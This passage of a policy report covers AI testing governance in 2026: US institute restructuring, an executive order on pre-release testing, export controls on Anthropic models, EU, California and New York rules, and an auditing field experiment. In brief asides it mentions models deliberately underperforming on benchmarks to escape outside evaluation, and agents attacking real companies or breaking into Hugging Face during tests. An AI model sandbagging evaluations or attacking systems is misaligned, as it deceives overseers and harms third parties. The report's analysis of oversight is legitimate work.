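The Trump administration tightened its control over AI testing in the US during the summer of 2026, before the White House request that kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute that September. In May, the US institute was signing agreements with more developers and still publishing evaluations. By November, it had stopped publishing and had no permanent director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story.

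### The renamed institute and its new agreements

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He complained at the time of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, observers expected the institute to shift from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing models.

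On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Meta was not among the five companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, but does not break the total down by company or model.

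Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Staff from across government could join the tests, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gave regular feedback. The agreements also allowed testing in classified environments, where staff can use questions too sensitive for ordinary networks. Few private evaluation groups could offer developers anything similar.

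NIST listed the benefits as shared information, voluntary improvements to products, and a clearer understanding within government of what AI can do and how the US compares with its rivals. It did not list informing the public. Its announcement did not include the text of the agreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether the renegotiation changed who may publish the results.

### What the June order provides

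A month later, on 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second route for testing models before release and put different agencies in charge of it. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April had alarmed officials, who then argued for weeks about how strict a testing programme should be. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI.

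*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in full in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the new process. They first had to build a classified benchmark to measure how well a model can hack. The NSA's director consults other officials and then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

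A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which they choose together. A bank or a water company might then use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems before criminals get access to the model.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would comply. The European Union's code of practice, by contrast, treats four weeks as the minimum for most evaluations. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The period ends when trusted partners receive the model, so the government may have somewhat longer before the model's public release.

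The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside the scheme. CAISI could presumably still test such a model under its own agreements, which concern national security more broadly, but it had only a small role in the new process. The order does not mention CAISI, though it requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that some officials thought Trump was giving a new group work that CAISI already did.

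Participation is voluntary, and under a separate clause the section cannot be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several possible gaps in this design. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could become targets for attackers.

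### Two withdrawn models and a limited launch

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with extra guardrails, had been available for less than a week. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called this a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, and restored them on 1 July.

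Export controls normally stop sensitive goods and know-how from leaving the country. They can also apply when somebody inside the US shows controlled technology to a foreigner, which lawyers call a deemed export. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, this concept fits chatbots poorly. A foreign user might one day obtain sensitive information from a chatbot, but the bureau that runs the controls has said that potential access alone does not count as releasing technology.

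The Commerce Department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items. However, the category that would have covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025. The legal basis was therefore doubtful, but the models still came off the market for nearly three weeks.

Before that episode had ended, the White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported on 25 June, citing one unnamed source. The request came from the offices of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Lutnick had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the day before, and reportedly wanted to be sure every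 relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

According to Axios, the government had never previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The source said that GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos and that officials wanted to be sure of the company's safeguards. White House staff had already been able to preview what the model could do.

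OpenAI confirmed the request on 26 June and opened a preview for a few partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

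### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the Trump administration has created a de facto licensing system for AI models. He made the case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and more briefly in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare. He accepts that no single step created a licence. But he argues that after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, any other developer would take a request from the White House as a threat. The administration could then decide what standards a model had to meet, who received it early and when the public could use it, although Congress had passed no law giving it that power.

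On 26 June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion as Conner, so Conner's politics do not fully explain the argument. Its author had predicted earlier that month that the order would lead to involuntary licensing, and saw the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof.

In the order, the administration describes the scheme as voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. The source who spoke to Axios also denied that the government had suddenly become stricter, and said that models this capable called for such precautions. OpenAI reluctantly agreed to the request.

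The order's wording supports the administration's position more than Conner allows. The clause on licensing only prevents officials from treating that section as a source of new power. The Commerce Department could still use the powers it already had, which another clause expressly preserves. The export controls therefore did not breach the order, though a company that read it on 2 June might reasonably have expected gentler treatment on 12 June.

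The lack of a statute is a bigger problem. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully impose licensing without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But a court can do very little about an informal request that a company has accepted. OpenAI would have had little to challenge in court until it refused the request and perhaps suffered the same consequences Anthropic just had.

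The launch of GPT-5.6 looked a lot like licensing, because OpenAI held back the general release of a finished product until the government approved it. Building permits usually come with a published code, a decision date and a right to appeal a refusal, but nobody has published a standard, deadline or right of appeal that applied to OpenAI. The evidence for a lasting system is weaker, because Conner's main examples involve two companies in a single month, before the government had finished its framework.

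Conner also concedes that a different administration might have acted against Mythos in the same way. He wants Congress to give presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. His main fear is favouritism. For example, officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or delay one company's launch while letting a competitor in which the president had invested go ahead. He does not allege that either has happened.

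The possibility of a delay also changes a developer's reasons for cooperating with testers. In May, a company that gave CAISI a model without safeguards could expect private advice in return. After June, the company might lose weeks of sales if its model showed impressive hacking skills, so it has a reason to show the government less. But a developer may also fix a flaw faster if the government can delay the launch, which it could not do in the joint tests of 2024.

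### The halt to publication

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government carried out the new order. CAISI would probably continue to test models and work with other agencies, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's report. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort". The halt was meant to be temporary but was still in force five months later, when ABC News carried the Associated Press story.

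The first known objection from Congress came from Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president. On 26 June he wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios and asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help companies and researchers outside government to build better tests. He also supported a role for the NSA and acknowledged the risk that foreign adversaries would steal American technology or sabotage it.

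Budd cited CAISI's September 2025 and May 2026 evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as examples of useful publications. CAISI had reported serious security weaknesses in the models, and Budd thought this helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Keeping such evaluations secret protects little, because anyone can download DeepSeek's open models and test them, as METR has done. If the halt also covers these evaluations, the government has stopped its own warnings about a foreign rival's products.

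### The unpublished framework

The order's 60-day deadline fell on 1 August. Two days later a White House official announced that the administration had finalized its voluntary tests, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results. The White House also did not disclose when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

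The companies learned more about the tests than the public did. Altman had visited the White House the week before to discuss them, and the administration invited Anthropic to a meeting about them on 4 August. The Information reported that OpenAI and Google were also invited. Consulting the companies makes sense because they have to supply the models, but independent testers and smaller developers had only the text of the June order.

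Several senators asked the administration for details that summer. In September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the dispute had reached the courts and that Protect Democracy, a campaign group, had criticised the lack of disclosure. CBS News (2026) reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished that month. The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information.

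The order neither includes nor exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own computers. In October, Conner still listed the range of models covered as an open question. Review before release is especially valuable for open-weight models because no government can recall downloaded copies the way Commerce recalled Fable 5. Yet some of the strongest come from Chinese developers, who have little reason to volunteer for tests run by the NSA, so a voluntary American scheme will in practice exclude many of these models.

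### What secrecy can protect

There are serious security reasons to keep some of this work secret. Criminals can learn from a detailed review of a model's hacking ability which product to steal or jailbreak, and for what purpose. Publishing the NSA's questions would spoil them as a test and reveal what the agency fears. The Journal linked the halt to officials' growing concern that people would misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

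These reasons apply much more strongly to some kinds of information than to others.

| Information | What the public had by November 2026 | Security case for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the hacking benchmark | Nothing | Strong, for the reasons above |
| Threshold for a covered model | Nothing | Moderate; it may reveal what the NSA considers dangerous |
| Results for a named American model | Nothing new from the US institute since the halt | Strong until the developer fixes any flaws, weaker afterwards |
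| Results for a Chinese model that anyone can download | Evaluations from before the halt | Weak; attackers can test the model themselves |
| Criteria for trusted partners | A general aim of securing critical infrastructure | Weak; criteria do not expose any particular system |
| Time limits and rights of appeal | Access for up to 30 days; nothing on appeals | Weak; these are administrative rules |

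The administration could publish the information in the last two rows now without helping hackers. It could also report each quarter how many models the agencies have tested and how many launches they have asked companies to delay. The UK institute keeps many of its findings secret for similar reasons, but it has published the results of hacking tests on several named American models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to check the classified work without publishing it. The paper argues that because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centres with secure facilities, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

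These centres do not depend on money from the developers they would assess, but they already work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be more independent of the companies than of the government. They would probably still catch technical errors, which is most of their job under the proposal, but they would be less likely to expose political interference.

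### Who runs the institute

CAISI changed directors repeatedly in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and dropped him within days. A department official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the department had asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

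The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. Appointing someone who has just left a company that the institute tests can create a conflict of interest. However, the UK institute's chief technology officer came from OpenAI, where Burns had also worked. If the Post is right that the White House objected specifically to Anthropic, the decision had more to do with the dispute than with a general rule on conflicts of interest.

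Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took the job instead. He resigned about three months later, and the Commerce Department confirmed his departure without giving a public reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director and still held both posts in November.

The institute also has a small budget of $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about one-eighth of the UK institute's. This makes it hard to compete with developers for staff. OpenAI had publicly asked policymakers to give the institute more support, which suggests that at least one company would rather deal with a capable technical agency than with several competing offices.

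On 29 September, the day Trump and AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord, he ordered that "Super Intelligence" replace "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By October the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It remained in the Commerce Department, but its staff were moving closer to the president.

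On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the institute's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official told The Information that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute.

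If this account and the Journal's are both correct, Cairncross was already helping to run the institute when he and others told it to stop publishing. His office also helped design the new framework and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. He could therefore influence how the government tested a model, whether it asked for a delay and what it told the public afterwards.

The Associated Press also reported on 8 November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute, and pointed instead to Trump's new AI task force and a report on risks that he had commissioned.

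Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the institute's work and alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. The second argument is somewhat persuasive, because a unit with $10 million and no permanent director is easy to ignore. Findings sent directly to Kratsios may also lead to action sooner than those that pass through the Commerce Department.

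There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But outsiders would normally detect interference by comparing an agency's reports with other testers' results, and CAISSI no longer publishes reports. The halt in publication and the move to the White House are therefore more worrying together than either would be alone. The informal reporting line adds to the concern because Congress cannot easily question an official about instructions that were never formally given.

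### British access to American models

The administration wanted to test new models first, so in September it asked American developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, not to share them with its closest partner, the UK institute, before release. The request kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute. Anthropic offered the model only to selected American organisations, so the institute could not test it as an ordinary customer after the launch either.

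After the US institute stopped publishing in June, the UK institute was the government tester still reporting on American models by name, including GPT-6 Astra. If the request had remained in effect, it would have had to wait for each model's launch before testing it, and the public would have learned of any problems even later.

The American request had some justification. A model that excels at finding software flaws will find them in US government systems too, and each additional tester is another place from which a model could leak. These risks are a reason to let American agencies test models first, but not to exclude an ally until launch day.

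Even a short American head start can use up most of the time available for British testing before a model's launch. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to give it to selected banks on 31 March and to the public on 14 April, and US agencies take their full 30 days. If the UK institute counts as another trusted partner, it receives the model along with the banks and has 14 days before the public launch, enough for its automated tests and perhaps some expert work. All three of its testing tiers take roughly five to seven weeks in total, so the 44 days it would have had from 1 March might have been enough. Testing in both countries at once would avoid the problem, as the two institutes showed in 2024.

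On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again share models with the UK institute before release. According to Reuters' summary of the report, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The next day the British government announced that its early access would continue, which fits the Telegraph's account.

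It is less clear whether the written rules changed. On 13 October, two days after the reported reversal, Conner's open questions still included whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Officials may have dropped the request without amending the framework. The UK institute has always needed developers' consent, and it may now also have to follow unpublished American rules.

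## Laws and agreements that call for outside testers

Nearly all the testing described so far happened because a developer agreed to it. By December 2026 the European Union and California had rules in force on outside testers, New York had a law about to take effect, and six companies had promised the White House they would hire auditors. The EU code comes closest to requiring outside tests before release, but companies choose whether to sign it. California requires large developers only to disclose whether outsiders were involved.

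### When the EU code expects an outside test

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale ones such as help with biological weapons. It does not require outside testers. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, describes these obligations in more detail. The experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter call it a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, in a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025. Companies that don't sign must show the European Commission that they meet the same obligations in some other way.

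The Decoder reported that the first draft asked signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", whether by the EU's AI Office or by private evaluators. The final safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), kept the general rule. With two exceptions, a developer must have qualified outsiders evaluate the model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests.

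A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process. In practice this will usually be the developer's own earlier model, because the developer has to know the reference model well. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and must not differ in ways that create new dangers. This sensibly spares minor updates. But the developer runs the benchmarks, and a model that underperforms on them, deliberately or because of a faulty test, could be exempted from the outside evaluation that would have revealed its real ability.

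The other exception applies when a developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The developer must have started searching early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the model's risks. It does not have to postpone the launch.

Evaluators qualify if they know the risk in question, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. Developers must give them adequate access, information, time and other resources. The code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time, so a developer could justify a shorter test if it had a good reason.

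### Access after release

Signatories also promise to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to a model once it is on sale, unless the model counts as similarly safe. The access covers the most capable public version, its reasoning traces if they exist, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers publish their criteria for choosing among applicants and may not train models on the evaluators' questions without permission.

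A developer may not retaliate against these evaluators by suing them or cutting off their access for testing a model or publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. Evaluators must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

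Under the code, an evaluator who reports a flaw can normally publish her findings six weeks later, even if the company dislikes her article. OpenAI's published contract terms contain no such deadline. Unlike the safe harbour proposals of 2024, the code's promise does not cover uninvited researchers.

### What the EU learns and what the public learns

Each signatory gives the AI Office a report on its model. The developer includes the outside evaluators' reports where these are available and confidentiality permits, and explains why it chose those evaluators. If nobody outside the company tested the model, the developer has to explain which exception applied.

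The public gets less information, because developers publish a summary of the report only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards. The summary describes the results at a high level and need not reproduce an evaluator's findings.

Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, but a company that ignores it will find it harder to show it has obeyed the Act. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The obligations applied from 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for those already on the market before August 2025, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025).

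### California's duty to disclose

Earlier versions of California's SB 53 would have required more outside scrutiny of AI developers than the final law does. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an early draft that would have required large developers to publish the results of third-party evaluations before deploying a model. In July 2025, a California State Assembly committee added a requirement for annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the audit requirement before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September.

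The law has been in force since 1 January 2026. When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and describe third parties' involvement. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), summarises the duty as disclosing the involvement of third-party evaluators "(if any)".

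Unlike the EU code, SB 53 lets a company comply by reporting that no third-party evaluator took part. The law sets no qualifications for evaluators, no minimum time and no level of access, so a company that gave one consultant chat access for an afternoon could truthfully report outside involvement. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties, and they must follow it. A company that promises outside tests in its framework and skips them therefore breaks the law, which gives companies a reason to keep such promises vague.

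Developers can redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify what they removed as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours regulation, doubts that this is enough. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without robust third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in egregious cases. The paper cites the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which the governor had commissioned and which used the tobacco industry to show how companies can mislead the public about evidence they hold. The criticism is sound on verification, because an official who reads that a company found no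 serious risk has little to check that claim against. But disclosure does reveal when a model has not been tested, and the company's customers and competitors can then ask why.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles California's SB 53 in this respect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to the California law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

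New York's Act will require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act does not require developers to hire an outside auditor or let anyone test their models before release. New York will therefore have a stronger supervisor than California, but no more independent evidence unless the new office obtains some.

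### The White House Accord

Federal rules are weaker still. The testing scheme in President Trump's June executive order is optional for companies, and Fortune (2026) described it as a voluntary collaboration. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also optional. Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. SpaceX, which owns xAI, represents xAI in the later discussions. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

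*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord's two-page text sets out four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and stop the models from hacking systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator should each check that these controls work. An independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

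Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes wording under which the outsiders assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". This differs from testing a model. An auditor could confirm that a monitor reads every conversation and sends its warnings to the right person without finding out whether it recognises a dangerous conversation. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could cover a group such as METR, which would probably test whether the monitor recognises danger, but a company could instead hire a firm that checks only whether the monitor reads the conversations and sends its warnings correctly.

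Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. The accord's text acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to form the internal teams, hire the outside auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance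 by that date.

An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have only 31 days before the committee's target date, and the standards for the controls might not arrive until the end of that period. The first board reviews will therefore probably rest mostly on what the companies' own staff report. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

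As of early December, the published commitments did not name the auditors or set minimum access to models and staff. They did not require auditors to report failures to the government or the public, and the accord provides only for reports to the board committee. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the accord also does not say who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how companies should handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then give a favourable opinion of them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour accredited assessors, but the gap she describes is plain from the accord's wording.

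### The argument over legal powers in Britain

The UK institute's lack of legal power has been a political question since its first year, when its leaders expected the government to put it on a statutory footing. In July 2025, the technology secretary was asked whether he would make testing before deployment mandatory, and a junior minister replied for him that the government would bring forward AI legislation. By April 2026 the emphasis had changed. Asked about compulsory independent assessments, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and that the institute's job was to build up evidence. Parallel Parliament records both answers.

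Narayan told MPs on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. He added that the institute already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. On 6 August, after the institute had disclosed its own July incident, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that he was still defending the voluntary system and had not ruled out a law.

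His argument was weaker in September than in July, because Anthropic had by then withheld Claude Mythos 5.1. In October the government announced AI security measures that, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026), included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed ten gaps in Britain's rules. They included the lack of statutory powers for model access, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a dangerous system. The committee has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. By convention the government has two months to reply, until mid-January 2027.

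A statutory power would make refusals visible, since a developer would have to break the law or argue in public that it did not apply. It would also make the institute less dependent on developers' goodwill. But Britain could most easily enforce such a law by keeping a model off the British market. That threat would have had little effect on Anthropic, which offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, even though this case best illustrates the need for the law. The law would also have to define what the institute may test. eWeek asked whether a requirement should cover only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access, which is the form in which Mythos 5 attacked real developers.

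### One model under two sets of rules

A hypothetical company with $3 billion in annual revenue has signed the EU code. Its new model is much better at biology than its last one, so neither exception to outside testing applies. The company gives a biosecurity group 20 business days with the model. The group finds that a version without safeguards gives useful help on 12 of 40 sensitive laboratory tasks, compared with 3 for the older model. The group also finds a jailbreak after five hours. The company blocks the jailbreak, but the group has no time left to check the fix. The company starts selling the model in Paris and San Francisco on the same day.

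| Fact | What the EU's AI Office receives | What the EU code makes public | What SB 53 makes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders tested the model | Yes, with the reasons for choosing them | Not necessarily | Yes |
| The score rose from 3 tasks to 12 | Yes, if the group's report is available and not confidential | At most a high-level description of the risk | The company's summary of its own results, which may omit the group's figures |
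| The group found a jailbreak | As above | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Nobody outside checked the repair | As above | Not necessarily | Only if silence would make the company's statements misleading |

European officials could learn a great deal from this test, but the European public might learn less than the public in California. Davis Wright Tremaine also contrasts California's public reports with the AI Act's disclosures to regulators. In practice the difference will be smaller, because California accepts a system card as the transparency report and the company will probably publish the same card everywhere.

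If the company had used no outside tester, it would have to disclose this in its Californian report, but not explain why. In Europe, it would have to justify the choice to the AI Office, which might investigate if the justification were not valid. A European fine could reach 3 per cent of the company's turnover, or $90 million, while the maximum in California is $1 million per violation.

### Objections to compulsory testing

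California's plan to wait until 2030 reflected a common worry that there are too few competent testers. A rough calculation suggests that the shortage is serious but manageable. If six developers each launch four important models a year, and each model needs a four-week test, that makes 96 weeks of work, or about two full-time teams. The EU code names four risks for every developer to consider: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Covering each with specialist teams would take about eight teams. The real number would be higher, since launches cluster and tests overrun. But evaluation groups are unlikely to hire people for work that a developer can cancel at will, so a firm legal duty to use outside testers, announced early, would help create the supply of testers.

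Security is a harder objection, since outside testers can leak secrets or, as in July, let agents attack real companies. Trump made a related point in defense of self-policing when he told reporters that it was "very hard" for someone to come in and examine such complex models. The EU requires testers to handle information securely in order to qualify, and developers can also keep the model on their own servers. Neither measure by itself would have stopped the July attacks, so any duty to test hacking ability should come with rules on containment. Those rules would also apply to developers' internal tests, such as the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

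The best-supported objection is that tests will become formalities. Desai warns that an evaluator may agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Even an honest test can mislead if it is cheap, and a developer that must commission a test has an incentive to buy a cheap one. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported a UK institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

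A law requiring each report to state its scope, budget, access and exclusions would stay useful longer than one fixing minimum budgets and methods. AI changes so quickly that a method written into law in January may be useless by December. An assurance process designed for Google could also cost a smaller firm more than its model earns. Desai wants expectations to match the risks. SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which protects small firms but also exempts any that build a dangerous model.

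## Evidence on who pays auditors and what developers disclose

Critics worry that developers will choose lenient testers, but few experiments have studied AI testers directly. The best evidence from elsewhere is a field experiment on factory pollution in India. The evidence on disclosure is more direct, because two research teams scored AI developers on it in December 2025.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

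Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the usual system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and smoke, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules included some safeguards, such as barring a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowing the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

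*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) shows that this worked badly. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator tested a new system in a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 in the old one.

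| | Usual system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees; in the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
| Re-checks | None announced | Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings without warning the plants |

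Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants in the usual system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for fine particles in smoke, and 73% of the reported readings fell just below it. The colleges found that 59% of plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

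About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the four economists' research centre, J-PAL, reports a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, which suggests a clearer effect on air than the article found.

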